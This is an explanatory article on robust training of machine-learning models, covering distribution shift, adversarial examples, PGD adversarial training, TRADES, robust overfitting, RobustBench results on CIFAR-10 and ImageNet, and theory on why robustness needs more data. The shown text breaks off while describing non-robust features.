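# Robust training against adversarial inputs and distribution shift: adversarial training, synthetic edge cases and domain randomisation

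## Why do models fail on inputs unlike their training data?

Robust training is a group of methods for making a machine-learning model work on inputs that differ from its training data. Inputs may differ because circumstances change, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, or because someone is trying to make the model fail. Three such methods are adversarial training, training on synthetic edge cases, and domain randomisation, all of which alter the ordinary way of training a model.

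A model is a function *f* with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. It takes an input *x*, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a label. To train it, engineers collect *N* examples, each an input *x* with its correct answer *y*, and choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the output gets worse. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts θ to make the average loss on the sample small:

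$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Empirical risk minimisation selects a model for its low average loss on the training examples, using that average as an estimate of the average loss over the whole distribution *P* that the examples came from. Engineers check the estimate by testing the model on examples held back from training. If those examples are independent draws from *P* and there are enough of them, the test result will be close to the true average over *P*. But two models can agree on nearly every input that *P* produces, and so have nearly the same average loss, while disagreeing completely on inputs that *P* rarely or never produces.

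Models that score equally well on familiar data can perform very differently on unfamiliar data. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), researchers trained many networks to detect breast cancer in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a hospital outside the training set. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. These slides are something of an exception, since the paper's main finding is that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data is strongly correlated. Still, ordinary test scores could not have shown which of those networks would work well at the new hospital.

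### Four ways in which inputs differ

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten data sets for studying such shifts, describe it with a simple formula. Data come from domains *d*, such as hospitals or groups of people, each with its own distribution, and the training data mix them in certain proportions *q*:

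$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

A model's training data contains no examples from a new hospital. Models trained in the ordinary way were 93.2% accurate on tissue slides from familiar hospitals, but only 70.3% accurate on the same kind of slides from an unseen one.

A change of hospital is a natural shift that can make a chest X-ray classifier miss far more cases of disease. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a network trained on X-rays from one American hospital and tested at another. It flagged 42% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the first hospital but under 1%, about one in 121, at the second. The network still gave most patients with edema a higher score than patients without it. The cut-off, the score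 above which the network flags a case, failed because the researchers had tuned it on data from the first hospital. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the same network ranked patients better than it had at the first hospital, possibly because the labels there were cleaner. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found lower performance outside the original setting in all six studies it compared, but the size of the drop varied widely. One model's specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients, while another model lost about one point of accuracy.

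Weather is also a natural shift. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five object detectors trained only on clear daytime driving scenes. Their detection scores fell by 19 to 35% in rain, 16 to 24% in snow and 50 to 63% at night, but hardly fell in fog. The test scenes came from a different data set, so the streets and cameras changed along with the weather, though the fog result suggests that those changes had little effect. The night figure probably overstates the problem because it gives equal weight to four kinds of object, and the night scenes contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. For cars alone, the score fell by 22 to 34% at night.

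Sometimes no new domain appears and only the mix of subgroups changes. Koh and colleagues give the example of a filter for toxic online comments. Its accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the worst group, where the groups depend on whether a comment mentions, say, Muslims or women. Such filters can learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The average conceals this because each group is small: if a group makes up 2% of the comments, raising its error rate from 8% to 44% costs less than one point of overall accuracy. The filter then does badly wherever that group makes up more of the traffic. (The *WILDS* figures show how bad shift can be, not how bad it usually is, since Koh and colleagues chose data sets on which it did substantial harm and left out others.)

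An *edge case* is a rare situation in which a system is likely to fail, whether or not an attacker is involved. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its cars over two of them in November 2026. One recall followed a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed an officer's directions, and that something then briefly hid the officer from view. The other recall was over cars driving into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that both recalls appear to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It also cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

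A model can perform well on average and still fail badly on an edge case. Waymo counted eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. In May it was providing over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), which covers an earlier recall over cars that could drive into standing water. At that rate, eleven incidents come to roughly four per million trips. A failure that rare hardly changes an average, and a training sample may not contain a single example of it.

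Finally, someone may deliberately alter or compose an input so that a model gets it wrong. Such an input is called an *adversarial example*. By 2004, for instance, spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to get past filters. An attacker who finds an input that works can use it repeatedly, however rarely it would occur naturally.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

The modern study of the subject began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They were testing an assumption that seemed too obvious to question: if a network classifies an image correctly, it will also classify images that look identical to it correctly. They took an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, and searched for the smallest change *r* that would make the network answer *l*. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so they minimised

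$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x + r,\; l)$$

while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The constant *c* sets the price of a large change. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. After changes that are very hard to see, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole series of different photographs "ostrich".

Random noise caused far less harm than adversarial changes. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits almost unreadable to a person still left about half the answers correct, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large left none correct. Adversarial examples built against one network also caused errors in others. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, built adversarial examples against one, and enlarged the changes somewhat. The other network misclassified 43% of these examples,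 compared with under 3% of images with random noise of the same size. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target network, because they can use a substitute they built themselves to find adversarial examples.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in pockets that are rarely encountered by chance but are found near almost every normal image. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation, that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the model's output.

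Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose that an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each value down where its weight is positive and up where its weight is negative. Every pixel value then pushes the score in the same direction. With *n* values and an average weight size of *m*, the score moves by

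$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has *n* = 3,072. If every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, the change to each value moves the score by only about 0.0016. Together, the changes move it by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8.

If the attacker instead moves each value up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.09. Both altered photographs differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but the chosen change moves the score about 55 times as far as the random one typically does. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, a score of 2.4 means the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 92%. The random change typically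 moves that probability by less than a percentage point. The chosen change takes the score to −2.4, so the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 92%.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with a larger ε of a quarter of the brightness range. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly over short distances, because such networks are easier to train. So the same trick should work with the gradient of the loss (the list of how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises) in place of the weights:

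$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \,\ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

This single step made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits. After training on random noise of the same maximum size, error rates on the attacked digits were still between 86% and 90%. That fits the argument, since random noise almost never points in the damaging direction.

The argument assumes that the average weight stays fixed as the number of pixels grows, but training might well produce smaller weights for larger images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a different explanation, based on the shape of the region that a network assigns to a class. The images that one network for these 3,072-value photographs confidently classified as a given class, such as "cat", had an effective dimension of about 3,060, whereas natural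 photographs of a class had one of about 10. If each class fills nearly all of the space, no image is far from any class. Salvatore and colleagues describe networks as still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work.

### Three kinds of claim about a model

The *perturbation set*, written *S*, is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input, such as all those that alter each pixel value by at most 8/255. The *threat model* is the full description of what the attacker may change, know and try, and of what counts as success. A typical threat model for image classifiers allows any change in *S*, gives the attacker the network's parameters, and counts any wrong label as a success. With the 8/255 limit, it excludes a strip of tape on a road sign, because tape changes a few pixels by much more than that.

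People who call a model "robust" may be making any of three claims. An *average claim* is that the model does well on average over a stated distribution *P*. It allows failures, provided that their total probability is at most some small number α:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x) \neq y\big] \le \alpha$$

A *searched claim* is that a stated search over a stated set found no failure. If *A* is the search and *A(x)* is the most damaging change it found in *S*, the claim for an input *x* is

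$$f\big(x + A(x)\big) = y, \qquad A(x) \in S$$

A *proved claim* is that no failure is possible anywhere in the set:

$$f(x + \delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \in S$$

The last two formulas differ much more than they appear to. If each of 3,072 pixel values can move by up to eight whole steps in either direction, *S* contains 17 to the power of 3,072 changes, a number with 3,780 digits. A search can try only a tiny fraction of them, so a better search may later succeed where an earlier one failed, whereas a proof has to cover them all by mathematical argument.

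Researchers usually report each claim as a share of test inputs. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right, *robust accuracy* the share that it still gets right under a stated attack, and *certified accuracy* the share for which somebody has proved that no change in *S* alters the correct answer. For the same model, test inputs and set, they always fall in this order:

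$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true worst case} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

Robust accuracy is an upper bound on a model's true accuracy under attack, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Robust accuracy can be far below clean accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard network that had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

Even a proof of robustness holds only for the specified set *S*. It gives no assurance about an X-ray from a new hospital, which is not an old X-ray with each pixel changed by at most 8/255. Robust and certified accuracy are also partly averages, because they are measured on test inputs sampled from some distribution *P*.

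### What the three training methods change

Ordinary training uses the examples as they come and gives each the same weight. The three methods make different choices about what to train on and how to weight it. Adversarial training replaces each input with the most damaging nearby version that a search can find within a set of allowed changes, called the perturbation set. Training on synthetic edge cases adds manufactured rare situations to the ordinary examples, in a much larger proportion than they occur in the world. Domain randomisation is mainly for robots and other agents that learn in a simulator. It randomly changes the simulator's appearance or physics in each episode and trains for good average performance across the variations, in the hope that reality will resemble another of these variations. All three methods require engineers to decide beforehand how far the inputs may vary,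 by choosing a perturbation set, a list of rare situations or a range for the random changes.

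## How does adversarial training work, and how far has it come?

Adversarial training lowers the average of the highest loss that an attacker could cause on each example. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on altered images in 2014, but most later work starts from the formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017):

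$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

This is a min-max objective. In the inner problem, the attacker looks through the perturbation set *S* for the change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the engineer looks for parameters θ that keep the average of these highest losses small. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no input would have an allowed change that could fool the model. For a large network, no known method solves the inner problem exactly and fast enough for practical training, so engineers use a search instead.

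### The search and the update

The usual search is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, one round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and shift every pixel value by a random amount of at most 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
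3. If a value now lies more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to the limit, and keep it within the legal range of brightness. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken about ten steps.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels as the correct answers.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, each step of the search is

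$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the search may change it to anything from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. Ten steps of two levels add up to 20, more than the 16 levels between the limits, so the search can reach any allowed value from any starting point. The next batch needs a new search because images that fooled the model before the update may not fool it afterwards. Because of the random start, the model also trains on a different altered version of an image each time training returns to it.

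Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search has found a true maximum. Under those conditions, the gradient at the altered image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

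### A worked example

Consider a linear classifier with two input features and the weights *w* = (2, −1). It computes the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. A training example has the features *x* = (0.5, 0.2) and the correct label +1. The margin, which is the label multiplied by the score, is 0.8, so the answer is right. The logistic loss is

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-0.8}\big) \approx 0.37$$

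An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.3 lowers the first to 0.2 and raises the second to 0.5. The margin falls to 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the model's answer is now wrong, and the loss rises to 0.74. Because the model is linear, no other allowed change increases the loss more.

Adversarial training now updates the weights on the altered point. For the logistic loss, the update adds a multiple of the point to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.5,

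$$w \leftarrow (2,\,-1) + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1}} \times (0.2,\; 0.5) \approx (2.05,\,-0.87)$$

The worst-case margin rises from −0.1 to about −0.02. A second update lifts it to about 0.05, and from then on the model gets this example right under every allowed change.

An ordinary update on the unaltered point would have changed the weights to (2.08, −0.97) and left the worst-case margin at about −0.07. Both kinds of update raise the margin of the unaltered point to about 0.85, but the attacker can lower it by 0.3 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The ordinary update raises that sum from 3 to 3.05, while the adversarial update reduces it to 2.92.

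### What the search can miss

The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the perturbation set, and each run of PGD climbs only one of them. If the search ends at the change $\hat\delta$, all that anyone knows is that

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\hat\delta),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The search therefore gives a lower bound on the true worst loss. Adversarial training lowers that bound, but this does not guarantee a lower true worst loss.

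To test how much PGD misses, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points but with almost the same loss, and none ended far above the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own model. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with a stronger set of four attacks called AutoAttack, gives 44.04% for a network trained by their method. A weak attack overstates robustness much more, since the network that scored 45.8% under 20 steps scored 56.1% under a single gradient step.

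The size of the network also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. A robust network has to classify slightly altered versions of an image correctly as well as the image itself, which takes a more complicated boundary between the classes. For CIFAR-10, Mądry's team used a network with layers ten times as wide as usual.

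### The cost, and why a single step can fail

Each step of the search requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, in addition to those for the update. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step search makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

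The obvious way to reduce the computation is to take one large step of 8/255, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, which takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that at this perturbation limit, the network learned to handle the single-step examples but had no robustness against PGD. A network that withstands multi-step attacks reasonably well can lose nearly all of that robustness within a single pass through the training data, while its accuracy on single-step examples goes up. Researchers call this sudden failure *catastrophic overfitting*.

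It is an extreme case of the lower-bound problem. Training can produce a network whose loss is low at an image and at the point where the single step lands, but has a high peak halfway along the straight line between them, at 4/255. The single step jumps over this peak, so the training loss looks excellent. A search that moves by 2/255 at a time would find the peak.

Engineers can prevent the collapse by starting the single step from a random point, by testing the network regularly with PGD and stopping when its robustness drops, or by adding a penalty when the gradient changes direction within the perturbation set. With such precautions, two methods that RobustBench lists as fast adversarial training, *Fast is better than free* and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (both 2020), reached 43.21% and 43.93%. Their networks scored almost as high as the one trained with Mądry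 and colleagues' method, although they were much smaller. The best results since then have still come from ten-step searches.

### TRADES

The objective of Mądry and colleagues gives engineers no direct control over how much ordinary accuracy they give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a model's errors under attack into two groups. Some inputs the model gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie so near the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, that an allowed change can carry them across:

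$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Their method, TRADES, has one term for each. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss for one example is

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta\, \max_{\delta\in S}\, \text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives the same class probabilities for both images and grows as the probabilities differ more. The first term trains the model to classify unaltered images correctly. The second trains it to give the same answer throughout the perturbation set, whether or not that answer is right. The search therefore looks for the change to the image that most affects the model's output. Zhang and colleagues start the search from a tiny random shift because the gradient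 is zero at the unaltered image, where the divergence is at its minimum.

In TRADES, β sets how much weight training gives to robustness relative to accuracy. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. A very large β would favour a model that gives the same answer for every image, since no attack could change that answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with 20-step PGD. Clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy 26.53% with β at 0.1, compared with 87.01% and 44.68% at 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at 5. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point over the same range.

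Raising β does not always increase robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. It was most robust at a β of 3, and raising β to 6 lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used a β of 5 for their networks, which have an older design.

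### Robust overfitting

Engineers can often train an ordinary network until its training loss is almost zero without harming its accuracy on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that after a certain point in adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises, so the network becomes less robust around images it has not seen. This *robust overfitting* sets in gradually and occurs with a strong multi-step search, so it is a separate problem from the collapse of single-step training.

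The simplest remedy is to stop training early or return to a copy of the network saved before the decline. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, where attacks were limited by the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel value, stopping early cut the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. Rice and colleagues found that with early stopping, the original PGD method did as well as the best methods of the time. Stopping at the right time could therefore have achieved much of the apparent progress from newer training losses, including TRADES. On RobustBench, their network scores 53.42% and TRADES 53.08%, though their network is larger.

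Overfitting usually means that a model has too few training examples. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are plenty for ordinary accuracy but apparently not for robustness. The largest gains in robustness since 2020 have come from adding more images.

### The record on CIFAR-10

These are some of the RobustBench results for a limit of 8/255, as they stood in spring 2026. (The limit for TRADES was slightly smaller, at about 7.9/255.)

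| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| PGD, as in Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
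| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The generated images come from *diffusion models*, which engineers train to remove noise from images. A trained model can turn pure noise into a new image by removing a little noise at a time. Engineers can also specify the class of each image, so that it comes with a label. Adversarial training then searches for the worst change to each generated image, as it does for any other image.

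WideResNet-70-16, a large network of a standard design, gained nine points with 100 million generated images, and almost five more with 50 million from a better diffusion model instead. Real photographs from outside CIFAR-10 had also helped the same network, which reached 65.87% with them in 2020. Generated images did slightly better a year later.

Other details of training changed between these entries, so the experiment by Wu and colleagues is better evidence of what generated images contribute. They trained one vision transformer many times and varied only the share of generated images. With none, it was 77.16% accurate on clean images and 56.85% accurate under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% generated images, it was 94.40% and 73.77% accurate. With only generated images, its accuracy under attack was 73.56%. Vision transformers need more data than older designs, so the effect is probably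 smaller for other networks. A PGD test of this kind also tends to give a figure about a point higher than AutoAttack.

The diffusion model can learn from the same 50,000 photographs, so its pictures contain little new information about cats or trucks. They still help because they vary so much that the network seldom sees the same one twice and has less opportunity to memorise. This fits with Wu and colleagues' use of the network from the end of training, without early stopping to limit robust overfitting.

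Researchers disagree about how much the quality of generated pictures matters. Bartoldson and colleagues made seven sets of pictures, from crude to very realistic, and found that better pictures gave a lower loss for the same amount of computation. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, suggest that realism may not be the main reason the pictures work. They point to earlier findings that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones, and this may lead a network to rely on fewer and simpler features. The two views are compatible, since crude pictures may give worse results because they are unrecognisable, not just because they are unrealistic.

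The last three points in the table came from larger scale. Bartoldson and colleagues first worked out how best to divide a given amount of computation between network size and the number of images. They then trained their best network on 300 million images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is a lot of computation for a task with ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and their projections suggest that much more computation would bring only modest gains.

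### Advances since 2024

The top of the RobustBench leaderboard has hardly changed. In July, Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* that the newest model listed there dated from 2024. In October, the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still named the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as the best on CIFAR-10. Bunzel gives a higher figure of 75.28% for MeanSparse, but that is its score under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench lists it at 73.10% because a further attack caused more errors.

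Some newer results are not on the RobustBench leaderboard. The largest vision transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. That beats the RobustBench record by more than a point on robust accuracy and by two points on clean accuracy, though the best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of clean images right, according to Bunzel. The new design accounts for only part of the gain. A smaller vision transformer, trained for about as long as earlier networks, scored 71.31%, and a larger one trained for the same time scored 72.17%. The rest came from training the larger one five times as long. Wu and colleagues also had to replace the usual optimisation algorithm, because the smaller transformer trained with it got only 75.06% of clean images right.

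Huang and colleagues found a second use for diffusion models in adversarial training. As a diffusion model removes noise from an image, its internal layers compute numbers that describe the image's content, and these descriptions change less under attack than those inside an ordinary classifier. Huang and colleagues therefore added a loss term that trains the classifier to make its internal description of an attacked image more like the diffusion model's description of the original. The diffusion model stays fixed during training, and the finished classifier runs without it.

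This improved both clean and robust accuracy. In a network trained without generated images, clean accuracy rose from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. The gain was smaller for a vision transformer whose training already included 50 million generated images, from 94.35% to 95.13% clean and from 71.31% to 72.03% robust. To test whether any network trained on noisy images could serve as the guide, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them. Robust accuracy fell below what they got with no guide. The descriptions seem to be useful because the diffusion model has learned to generate images.

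Robust accuracy has also risen on larger images, though it remains lower than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test it with a limit of 4/255, half that used for CIFAR-10. In the tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with RobustBench, an ordinary network classifies 76.52% of clean images correctly and none under attack. The best robust accuracy among the 2020 entries is 38.14%. The highest is now 59.68%, from a network with 78.62% clean accuracy. Most of that rise came without generated images, since Bunzel counts only one ImageNet model in thirty that used extra training data.

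Generated images do help on ImageNet, however. Huang and colleagues took a mid-sized network pretrained on a large image collection and trained it adversarially on ImageNet, reaching a robust accuracy of 49.40%. Adding four million generated images raised this to 54.34%, and adding the guidance from the diffusion model raised it to 56.42%, about three points below the record held by a larger network.

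## Why has adversarial training not solved the problem?

The most robust networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10's test images under attack. Researchers have attributed this to a shortage of training data, fragile patterns in the images, the shape of the regions that networks assign to each class, and flaws in the test. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

Adversarial training works well on the training images but much less well on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that classified nearly all of CIFAR-10's training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found the same pattern in networks whose robustness they could prove. These networks were large enough to be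 robust around 50,000 training images, but their robustness did not carry over to new images.

### How much more data robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues showed that such a gap can arise in a very simple problem. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of *d* numbers,

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here θ is a fixed list of numbers, each about 1 in size, that the learner must discover, and *g* is random noise. The noise level σ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so when the dimension *d* is high, the noise added to each number is larger than the signal.

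One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. If the learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier, the error rate is very likely to be at most 1%. Now suppose that an attacker may change each number by up to ε. The same method, averaged over *n* examples, still works if *n* is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. But if

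$$n \;\le\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

then every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/d)$ under attack, which is hardly better than guessing.

Ignoring constants, a rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Weights learned from one example are mostly noise, of size $d^{1/4}$. On an ordinary input this noise largely cancels, and the *d* small signals add up to a score of about *d*. But an attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. The noise does not cancel in that sum, so the reduction is about $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$. Averaging *n* examples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the reduction drops below *d* only when *n* exceeds $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

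A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this. After *n* examples, the learner has at best an estimate *z* of the centre of the +1 class, with the other class centred at −*z*. The attacker can subtract *z* from inputs in the +1 class and add it to inputs in the other. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those *n* examples. When *n* is small, every entry of *z* is smaller than ε, so the attack stays within the limit.

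For an input of 3,072 numbers, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, but the unknown constants mean this figure cannot predict how much extra data photographs would need. The amount also depends on the problem. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second case in which every number in an unaltered input is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the data a network needed to become robust on handwritten digits, which are almost black and white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

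Prach and Lampert constructed a problem with a far larger gap. Their version for 50,000 training examples has 23 features. The first 22 are each randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary lookup table with 2²², or about 4.2 million, entries maps them to the label. The last feature is tiny, but its sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can use that sign alone, but an attacker can set the feature to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to learn the table, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of its entries. Averaged over all possible tables, robust accuracy cannot exceed 50.6%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for each table.

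Prach and Lampert found a similar but much less extreme pattern in CIFAR-10. They split the photographs into 3,072 independent directions, ordered by how much the photographs vary along each. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left only about 2% of the total, but an ordinary network trained on what remained got about 85% of test images right. Those remaining signals are so faint that a small perturbation can overwrite them. The top 16 directions hold 72% of the variation, but a network trained on them alone got only 43% of test images right.

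They also varied the number of training photographs while keeping total computation fixed. Each doubling raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points, for image changes with an overall length of up to 36/255. Extra computation on the same photographs helped much less.

The gains from generated images also fit this explanation, although the record-holding network is still far from fully robust even after training on 300 million of them. This shortfall does not refute the theory, because the theory assumes fresh examples from the true distribution, and the generated images all derive from the same 50,000 photographs.

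### Predictive but fragile features

More data might not be enough if the most useful patterns in the data are fragile. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data.

In a simple example, the label *y* is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals *y* 95% of the time and −*y* otherwise. Another 100 weak features each have a mean of 0.3*y* and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

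If an attacker may shift every feature by 0.6, the mean of the weak features moves from 0.3*y* to −0.3*y*. Their average, which is right 99.9% of the time without an attack, is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign because 1 − 0.6 is still positive, so a classifier that uses it alone stays 95% accurate. An engineer who wants a classifier that withstands this attack therefore has to give up 4.9 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

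A mixture of the two does not escape the conflict. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an input from the other class with a wrong strong feature. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the unaltered data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of them, because each time it does so it makes an error. Under attack, it therefore gets at most 0.95 × 1/5, or 19%, of inputs right. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's clean error rate is at most δ,

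$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Tsipras and colleagues also found a conflict between robustness and accuracy on real images. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy when they used the full data sets, although it improved clean accuracy when they used very few training examples, especially on handwritten digits.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real photographs contain *non-robust features*, meaning patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A person would see, for instance, a normal picture of a dog labelled "ship".

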